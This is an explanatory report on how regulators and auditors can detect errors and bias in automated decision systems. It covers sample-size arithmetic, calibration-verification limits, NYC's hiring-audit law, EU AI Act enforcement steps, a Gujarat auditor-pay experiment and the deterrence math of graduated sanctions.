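An indicator is a number computed regularly from the records, such as the share of applications refused. Suppose the housing office makes 480 decisions per working day and normally refuses 10% of them, or 48. If the daily count varies only by chance, its standard deviation is √(480 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6.6. An official who investigates any count at least three standard deviations above normal would therefore act at 68 refusals. A faulty update that wrongly refused 30 extra tenants a day would usually trigger an investigation at once. An error that caused one wrong refusal in every hundred decisions would add only about five a day and would usually go unnoticed.

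The office can count refusals from its own letters even if the vendor withholds the log, but to count errors, someone has to establish what the right decision would have been. New York City's technology office had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Some indicators look good because the checking is poor. The appeals contractor checks only that the letter matches the file, so it rejects complaints from tenants whose files are wrong. A manager who tracked the share of successful appeals would see a low figure and might conclude that the decisions were accurate.

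People harmed by an automated decision can complain directly if they recognise the error and have somewhere to report it. New York City had no formal process for public concerns about AI at the time of the follow-up audit. The City Council has since required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to set one up. The office was due by June 2026, but City & State could report only that the budget had six positions for it. In the EU, Article 85 of the AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

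The operator is the first to report incidents. Article 26 requires it to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the operator has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authority.

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in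 a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

A serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A loss of 200 euros a month does not clearly qualify. A lawyer could argue that wrongly withholding housing benefit breaches fundamental rights, but the vendor is the first to judge whether an incident is serious, and it has little reason to agree.

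Detecting smaller faults therefore depends mostly on Article 72, which requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data that operators "may" supply. If the housing office does not share its complaints with the vendor, the vendor can analyse all the data it has and find nothing wrong. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission will issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the logging duties begin for benefit software.

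Under the same amendments, a provider that built both a system and its underlying general-purpose model will usually report instead to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office then informs the authority in the provider's country, which may not be where the tenants live. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the tenants.

### How many decisions a monitor must check

Neither the daily count nor the complaints would reliably expose an error rate of 1%, so someone has to draw decisions at random and work out the right answer for each. If errors occur independently at rate e, the chance that a single decision is correct is 1 − e, and the chance that n decisions are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing an error, the monitor needs

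(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − e) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

The monitor must check 299 decisions if the error rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives approximately the same numbers. Because the housing office makes only 10,000 decisions a month, the numbers fall to 294 and about 2,590 if the monitor never checks the same decision twice.

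At twenty minutes per case, 299 checks take about 100 hours and 2,995 take about 1,000 hours, which is a month's work for six people. Even if the monitor finds no errors in 299 decisions, the true error rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean nearly 100 wronged households a month.

The formula also assumes that the examiner recognises every error. If the examiner spots only half of them, a 1% error rate is effectively 0.5%, and the sample needs 598 cases. An examiner who, like the appeals contractor, compares each letter only with the file will not detect merged records, however large the sample.

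Random selection also matters for estimating how common problems are across all cases. New York's child welfare agency reviews the 3,000 investigations with the highest predicted risk, which is sensible if the aim is to help the children in most danger. But the share of problems in those cases is a poor guide to the share in the other 47,000.

An overall error rate can hide a higher rate in a small group. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 monthly decisions concern tenants whose names come from another alphabet, and that the supplier confuses their records more often. If they receive 20 of the 100 wrong letters, their error rate is 4%, compared with about 0.8% for everyone else.

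A random sample of 299 decisions would include about 15 from this group and have only a 45% chance of including any of the group's errors. Raising that chance to 95% takes 1,497 decisions if the monitor samples from all tenants, but only 74 if the monitor can sample from the group directly. Finding one error would not prove that the group has a higher error rate than other tenants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, the monitor would need roughly 370 decisions from the group and 370 from other tenants.

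### What the verification tax proves

Counting errors is easier than measuring calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated program is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Calibration would matter to the housing office if the program referred low-confidence files to staff, since an overconfident program would refer too few.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a limit on how precisely anyone can measure calibration error from m randomly drawn cases with known answers. In the worst case, and apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the uncertainty is at least

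(L × ε / m)^(1/3)

where ε is the model's error rate and L limits how sharply the mismatch can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many cases. With L = 1, checking 2,995 decisions at an error rate of 0.1% leaves an uncertainty of about 0.7 percentage points, seven times the error rate. The uncertainty falls as a model improves, but more slowly than the error rate does, which is why Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit.

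If the expected number of errors in the sample (m × ε) is below about one, no method can reliably detect a calibration error as large as the error rate itself. Simply counting errors gives a similar result. With one expected error, the chance of seeing at least one is about 63%, and meeting the 95% standard requires about three expected errors.

Wang also proves that a model cannot establish its own calibration without the right answers, and neither can a second model that sees only the first one's inputs and outputs. A calibrated and a badly calibrated model can produce identical outputs, so a judge without the answers cannot tell them apart. This worst-case result does not rule out a judge that consults the original tenancy records, which supply some of the answers. Wang's experiments are less persuasive than the proof because some of the reported correlations between confidence and calibration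 error appear to rest on only three groups of cases.

A monitor who can choose which confidence levels to test reduces the uncertainty much further, to the order of √(ε/m), or about 0.06 percentage points in the same example. Small groups still require more cases, as in the housing example. If the monitor has to sample from everyone, a group that makes up 5% of the population requires 20 times as many.

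In a chain of systems, each stage can, in the worst case, multiply the number of cases needed to verify calibration by L, so ten stages with L = 2 require 1,024 times as many. Wang measured an L of 3.05 for a real two-stage chain, compared with 1.41 for a single model. The bound is infinite for abrupt steps, such as deciding whether two records belong to the same person. The housing office therefore has no guarantee that it could verify the calibration of its whole chain from final outcomes. It can still count wrong letters, because the simple formula assumes nothing about how smoothly confidence and accuracy vary.

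### The objection about sensitive data

The monitor can use 74 cases instead of 1,497 only if it knows which tenants belong to the group. Critics can reasonably object that such monitoring creates lists that make discrimination easy. An agency could later use a file of tenants' ethnic origins or disabilities to look for fraud, and a thief could publish it. EU data protection law forbids processing such data unless an exception applies.

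Much of the work can be done without such a file. A monitor doesn't need to know anyone's ethnicity to estimate the total error rate or to discover that the supplier merges records. But the total error rate will hide some harm. Removing ethnicity from the program's inputs would not prevent that harm, since in this example the mistakes come from the names.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow a limited exception. Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends the same permission to operators and to other AI systems where the bias could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The recitals of the European Union regulation justify the extension by pointing out that operators can cause bias too. The conditions are strict:

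- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits re-use, applies measures such as replacing names with codes, and controls and documents access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The organisation records why it needed the data.

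These safeguards answer much of the objection, but they make outside checking harder. The housing office could count errors by ethnic group, but Article 4a would not let it share the underlying records with a tenants' association, and an examiner who arrived after the records were deleted could not repeat the count. The permission also doesn't require operators to look for bias, so an office that doesn't want to find any can choose not to check.

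Asking tenants about their background is less intrusive than keeping a list. The office could draw about 1,500 decisions at random and invite those tenants to give this information to a separate statistics body, which would return only the error counts. If everyone replied, about 75 answers would come from the small group. In practice many would not, and those with the most reason to distrust the housing office might be the least willing, so the survey could miss the tenants it was meant to protect.

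## Independent audits and who pays for them

In an audit, an outsider checks an organisation's account of its own system, but the organisation usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports too many faults may lose the next contract, so this arrangement can bias the findings. New York City left most of the process to employers when it began requiring audits of hiring software. Economists in India tested a different arrangement on auditors of polluting factories.

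### What an auditor does and needs to see

An auditor chooses the criteria, obtains access, runs tests and reports a finding. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, derives criteria for hiring software partly from the text of New York's law and partly from the auditors' experience of testing such systems. The choice of criteria can decide the result. In the housing-benefit scheme, an audit reveals the merged records only if it checks whether the payment is correct, rather than whether the letter matches the file.

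Access determines which tests are possible. The table compares three kinds.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only: submit cases and see the results | Whether changing one detail, such as a name, changes the result | How often real cases go wrong, and why |
| Data and code | How real cases came out, and which rule or threshold produced each result | Whether staff follow the program's advice or ignore it |
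| The organisation: interviews, contracts, internal papers | Who chose the threshold, how much weight staff give a score, what happens to complaints | Errors in the program that nobody inside has noticed |

Queries have the advantage that an auditor can repeat them without relying on the organisation's records. But an auditor who sent invented tenants to the vendor's program would find that it calculated every payment correctly. Reading the vendor's code would not reveal the error either, because it entered earlier, at the data supplier. When several organisations contribute to a decision, it matters which of them give auditors access as well as how much access they give.

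*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted data access and disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor among the obstacles auditors frequently meet. Companies tend to object that access would expose trade secrets. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point to a compromise that other researchers have proposed, in which the auditor can run any test on the system through a remote connection without seeing the model's internal numbers.

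### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial hiring software (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

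The definition of a tool is partly technical and partly about how the employer works. The software must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and it must "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. Under the department's rules, that means the employer does at least one of these things with the tool's score, tag or ranking:

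- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or in the outcome of the audit. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two:

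impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the sample's median.

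US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether an employer discriminated. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with it, though the figure could help someone suing under another law.

The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that it will use the tool. The text on intro.nyc, a site that tracks city legislation, requires this notice at least ten business days in advance. Applicants can ask for a different method of assessment, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The law doesn't specify whether each tool,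 applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation.

All these duties fall on employers, although most lease their tools from vendors. Typically, neither the employer nor the auditor it hires has direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its software. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely leave the auditor to decide how to gain access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

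### Employers decide whether the law covers them

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to look for audit reports and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Most of these employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere in the job market. The city keeps no central collection of the reports, so any count depends on the search. The same researchers had found reports from 14 employers within a month of the law's start. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, the journalist Fleischer-Black reported finding five companies' results by mid-September, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

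The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool. Others may have decided that the law doesn't cover their tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have a report they prefer not to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

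Those 23 may all have been right, because employers can easily fall outside the law's definition. Suppose two employers lease the same program. The first gives the program's score 40% of the weight in each decision and gives 30% each to an interview and a work sample. The score outweighs every other criterion, so the employer needs an audit. The second gives all three equal weight and never lets the score overrule anything else. It needs no audit, and its applicants get no notice, although the software may disadvantage them just as much.

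Only someone with access to the organisation could check those weights, and an employer that expects a poor result has a strong incentive to choose the second arrangement, or at least to say that it has. Because a company can escape the obligation by describing its procedures differently, compliance is close to voluntary. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, called the law "absolutely toothless" in an article by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

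Employers had tried to narrow the definition while the city was drafting its rules. Using interviews and an analysis of public comments, Lara Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying influenced the definition, according to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues. One comment from October 2022 on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rulemaking site asked for "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" to be removed.

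Wright and colleagues recommend basing the definition on what a tool does. Any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer claims to use the result. Some employers would then pay to audit scores they hardly look at. The narrower definition, which depends on how employers use the score, also gives them a reason to rely less on automated scores, and one company reported that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. But an inspector could establish what a tool does without reconstructing how a hiring manager weighed its output.

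### What the published audits measured

The audit results that employers published are probably better than those of the tools in use overall. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios from the published reports, and only nine were below 0.8. However, auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

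Gerchick and colleagues later analysed 116 audits from 44 reports that employers and vendors had posted by early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's lower figure because each audit contains many ratios and the later sample was much larger.

Many of the ratios are also uncertain because applicants often don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference that could make. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* further applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

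s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Both limits assume that everyone of unknown background belonged to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. Suppose the tool selected 45 of a group's 100 known applicants, 50 more applicants are of unknown background, and the most-selected group's rate is 50%. The published ratio would be 0.9, but the true one could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. By this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. If the applicants of unknown background were distributed like the rest, the share would be 28%.

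The median cutoff that the law prescribes for scoring tools can also hide a disparity. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 5% ÷ 15%, or 0.33.

Some audits were only loosely connected to the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. When there is too little historical data, auditors may use test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit could not show how the tool treats people.

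The calculations are routine. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to streamline compliance. They also list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the problems that lawmakers should address, and faster calculations would not improve either.

### One problem or seventeen

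In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations.

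The 17 potential violations may have come from fewer than 17 companies. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that they involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The comparison also covers only companies that had published something, so it doesn't show how many others should have.

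The department relied mainly on complaints to find those others, and complaints rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% were misdirected. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but with so few complaints it would have had little evidence either way.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it may do so and rarely does. The department cited limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of technical experts. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller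 had found.

The department has since become more active in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It remains unclear whether any employer has paid a penalty under Local Law 144.

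### Paying pollution auditors from a common pool

Better enforcement would still leave employers choosing and paying their auditors. The best evidence on changing that comes from Gujarat, an Indian state that has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier plants since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the roughly 40,000 rupees needed for a proper audit of a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

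Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a reform. They took 473 plants and chose about half at random to receive a package of changes for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
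- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system, and late in the second year engineers re-measured a sample of those too. The plants' own auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

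Under the reform, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed group. This is strong evidence that the old arrangement caused most of the dishonesty, and changing it was much easier than replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones would have been.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

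### How far the results apply to software

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose abruptly when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the bonus helped, but there was no randomized comparison to confirm it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher fees without re-checks, for example, would let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

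Re-checking is harder for software than for a chimney, where a second engineer can insert another probe. A second auditor who recalculates an impact ratio from the employer's spreadsheet confirms only the arithmetic, so the re-checker needs the original records. In the housing-benefit scheme, a body independent of the housing office could assign an auditor to examine 400 decisions and pay the auditor from a levy on the four organisations. Another examiner would then rework 80 of them from the original tenancy and income documents, and the first auditor would risk losing pay for having passed the merged records.

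Random assignment also has a drawback when auditors need a long time to learn each client's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. They acknowledge that their results might not apply to other industries, and that auditors and re-checkers might begin to collude over a longer period.

The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided audits. About 30% of plants submitted no report in the first year, with no significant difference between the two groups. Those plants usually claimed that the rule didn't apply to them. New York would have the same problem on a larger scale. The city cannot assign auditors to employers, or collect a fee from them, until it knows which ones the law covers.

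### Audits by outsiders and the people affected

Students, academics, civil rights researchers and the Comptroller's staff, none of whom the employers were paying, found the weaknesses in New York's audits. One employer withdrew its report, but it is still available because outsiders had archived a copy. This is a good argument for giving outsiders a formal role. They have no contract to lose, and they can ask questions that the law left out, such as how a tool treats disabled applicants.

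People subject to the decisions also know things that an auditor may not. The tenant whose records were merged could recognise that someone else's income was in her file. In the review of 77 commons, accountability to users was more strongly associated with success than any other feature of monitoring, and letting a tenants' association help choose the auditor would bring some of that accountability to software. The association could not do the audit alone, since it would see only the cases its members brought and might want to find errors. Gerchick, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, and colleagues addressed a similar worry about campaigners by publishing their data and code so that others could check the analysis.

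A more basic objection to auditing is that it can lend a system approval without changing how anyone behaves, which critics call "audit washing." Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor claimed its audit had ensured its screening was free of bias, although the public version of the audit omitted basic figures. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" its standards even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

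The objection is convincing for Local Law 144, which requires no action after a bad result. The law even gives employers a reason not to publish, because a low published ratio is evidence for anyone who wants to sue, and publishing nothing has so far carried little risk. In Gujarat, by contrast, more honest audits led plants to pollute less, presumably because the plants expected more reliable reports to reach a regulator with a record of punishing serious polluters. But plants only slightly over the limit had less to fear, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

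Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they start using a tool. Wright and colleagues propose that the law define tools by what they do. If the law did both, an inspector could establish a violation by finding that an employer used a tool to rank applicants without a registered audit. The inspector would not have to determine how much anyone relied on the ranking.

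## Graduated sanctions and the arithmetic of deterrence

A penalty deters an operator from breaking a rule only if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain, so it has to be very large when inspectors catch few violations. Yet in the long-lasting commons that Ostrom studied, first offenders paid very small fines. A low first penalty can work, but only with good detection, which software regulators often lack.

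### When a violation does not pay

Suppose the law requires someone at the housing office to check every decision before the letter goes out. Eight minutes per file at €30 an hour comes to €4, so checking 10,000 decisions a month costs €40,000. A manager who skips the checks saves the office that amount each month.

Let G be the gain from a month of violation and S the sanction. The detection probability, p, is the chance that someone finds the violation that month and sanctions it. On average the office ends up with G − p × S, so skipping the checks doesn't pay when

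p × S ≥ G

The smallest sanction that deters is therefore G ÷ p, which is €400,000 at p = 0.1 and €80,000 at p = 0.5.

The detection probability, p, is the probability that a violation leads to a penalty. Suppose a violation can be discovered only through one person's complaint, and three in four complaints are misrouted, as happened with the test calls to New York's hotline. Then p is a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and the sanction needed to deter the violation is four times as large.

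Starting with a warning makes deterrence harder. If p is the same every month, the first finding takes 1 ÷ p months on average. At p = 0.1 that is ten months, and the chance of no finding in the first ten months is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the first finding brings only a warning and the office carries on, the first fine comes with the second finding and has to cancel all the savings made up to then.

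| Monthly detection probability | Average wait for a first finding | Saved by then | Average wait for a second finding | Saved by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 months | €2,000,000 | 100 months | €4,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 months | €400,000 | 20 months | €800,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 months | €80,000 | 4 months | €160,000 |

A manager who plans to stop as soon as the warning arrives is even harder to deter. The office keeps everything it has saved, and the size of later fines doesn't matter because it never incurs them. The authority can demand the savings back along with the warning, although an office that stops before anyone notices still keeps the money. The authority can also check more often after a warning. If that raises p from 0.1 to 0.5, a fine of €80,000 for the next finding is enough to make continuing unprofitable.

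The formula assumes a manager who knows p and cares only about the average financial result. Many managers also fear for their reputation or want to obey the law, and a smaller sanction is enough to deter them. Others are convinced that nobody will ever check, and a larger fine may have no effect on them.

### Why first penalties are low anyway

Authorities sometimes punish an organisation that did nothing wrong. If that happens with probability q, a compliant office loses q × S on average, and obeying the rule pays only when

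(p − q) × S ≥ G

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.02, the sanction has to rise from €400,000 to €500,000. An office that does everything right then faces an expected loss of €10,000 a month.

A second finding against an office is much more reliable than a first. Suppose 10 of 100 offices skip the checks, and an examination detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Examining all 100 offices flags, on average, 8 offenders and 4.5 innocent offices, so 36% of the findings are wrong. If the authority examines every office again and no office has changed its behavior, about 6.4 offenders and 0.2 innocent offices will have two findings against them, so only about 3% of the offices with two findings are innocent. This is a good reason to save heavy penalties for repeated findings, provided the mistakes are independent. They are not independent when an examiner misreads a rule, because the same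 examiner will probably misread it again.

Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment*, cite theoretical studies of criminal law in which wrongful convictions are part of the reason that punishing repeat offenders more harshly is the best policy. They also mention learning as a reason. A vendor's update can put the housing office in breach without anyone there knowing. The prospect of a fine may encourage staff to look more carefully, but a warning also shows them what to look for.

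Severe first penalties can discourage reporting too. An office that discovers its own violation can report it and pay a reduced penalty R, or keep quiet and face an expected loss of p × S, the probability of being penalized times the full penalty. If it considers only the money, it reports when R is less than p × S. At p = 0.1 and S = €400,000, R has to stay below €40,000. An inspector who considers €400,000 absurd for a small lapse may also decide not to record it, so raising S can lower p.

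### Graduated and flat penalties compared

Researchers call penalties "graduated" when they rise with the seriousness of an offence or with repetition. Shimao and Nakamaru studied the first kind in a computer simulation with 2,500 players. Groups of four contributed to a shared pot, and each player could then pay to punish others who had contributed too little. Strict punishment imposed the full penalty for almost any shortfall below a player's threshold, while graduated punishment shrank the penalty steadily as the contribution approached the threshold. Players with low scores were more likely to die, and the offspring of other players replaced them.

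After a million generations, strict punishment had produced more cooperation than graduated punishment among players who always met the same neighbours, but less among players who met random partners. Players in the model could benefit from harming a neighbour, because the neighbour's death might make room for their own offspring. Regulators have no such motive, so the result for fixed neighbours does not show that they should be strict with companies they meet every year. The model also contains no memory of past offences, so it cannot test penalties that rise with repetition.

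van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, did test repetition, in a laboratory game where participants shared a resource and sanctioned one another. Penalties that depended on a player's history of violations worked better in the long term than strict ones. There was only partial support for letting players choose their own system of sanctions. The experiment is the closest of these studies to a sanction ladder, although its players were equals who could all punish each other, unlike tenants and a housing office.

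Differences between people may also matter. The main finding of Iwasa and Lee's 2013 paper is its title, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. An example shows one way this could happen. If the fine is the same for skipping ten checks as for skipping all of them, an office so short of staff that it will skip some regardless has no reason to do the rest. A fine that grows with the number skipped gives it a reason, while still deterring offices that have less to gain from skipping checks.

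Historical records give less support to graduated sanctions. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) compared the written rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, England and Spain, each of which had lasted at least 180 years. Commoners who could govern themselves used fewer sanctions and reserved graduated ones mainly for immediate threats to the resource. Some rules set different penalties for the same offence depending on the circumstances or the offender's status. Like Ostrom's original cases, these commons all lasted, so they cannot show whether graduated sanctions help a commons to survive. Written rules also omit informal pressure, which may have produced much of the compliance.

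These comparisons don't show that graduated penalties are generally better than a flat penalty. For automated decisions, the arguments about mistaken findings and voluntary reports are stronger reasons to start with a low penalty.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite advised regulators to start with persuasion, escalate if a company does not cooperate, and return to milder measures when it does. Their example had six steps: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and permanent loss of the licence. They drew the steps as a pyramid because a regulator should use the lowest ones most often.

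Companies take mild sanctions seriously because severe ones may follow. But a regulator also needs sanctions in between. If it can only write letters or close a company down, its threat is weak, since everyone knows it won't close a company over a minor breach.

Graduated sanctions can be slow to escalate. If each step required a new finding and p stayed at 0.1 a month, climbing all six would take five years on average, during which the housing program would make 600,000 decisions. A regulator can avoid most of the wait by setting a date for a second inspection when it issues the first warning, and it can skip steps when the harm is serious.

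Regular contact can make the regulator too friendly with the company. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups access to the regulator's information and a seat in its negotiations. A tenants' association could take that role in the housing-benefit scheme.

### The steps available in EU law

The EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) each give authorities a range of measures against automated decision systems. Neither law requires authorities to use them in a set order.

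| Step | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Warnings, if national law provides for them | Warning about planned data processing, reprimand for a breach |
| Correct | Order to make the system comply | Order to make the processing comply |
| Restrict | Provisional limit or ban on supplying the system | Temporary or permanent limit or ban on the processing |
| Remove | Withdrawal or recall of the system | Erasure of data |
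| Fine | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover |

If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 of the AI Act requires it to evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the responsible organisation to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the organisation fails to do so, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system on the national market. Other member states and the European Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice that the Act prohibits.

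The housing program makes about 7,200 decisions in fifteen working days, even though that is fast for a regulator. The article also sets no deadline for the evaluation that comes first. Authorities will have few breaches to find until the delayed duties for high-risk systems take effect.

Article 99, in *Chapter XII*, of the Act, sets the maximum fines:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices.
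- €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those of providers and the organisations that use their systems.
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

For large companies the higher of the two figures applies, and for small and medium-sized ones the lower. Since July 2026 the lower figure has also applied to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, except for prohibited practices. The lower maximum protects small companies from ruin, but it can be too low to deter them. Suppose a small vendor with a turnover of €10 million saves €40,000 a month by leaving out required tests. Its fine cannot exceed €300,000, so it is deterred only if p is at least 40,000 ÷ 300,000, or about 13% a month.

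When setting a fine under the AI Act, authorities consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how many people it harmed, what the organisation gained, whether it acted deliberately and whether it reported the breach itself. Unlike the GDPR's list of factors, the Act's list does not expressly mention earlier violations. An authority can still count them as an aggravating factor, but the Act does not require fines to rise with repetition.

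The Act's 2026 amendments added several middle steps for systems that the European Commission's AI Office supervises, including those that are part of very large online platforms. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding, and the AI Office can reopen the case if the company breaks them. Before deciding that a company has broken the rules, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering.

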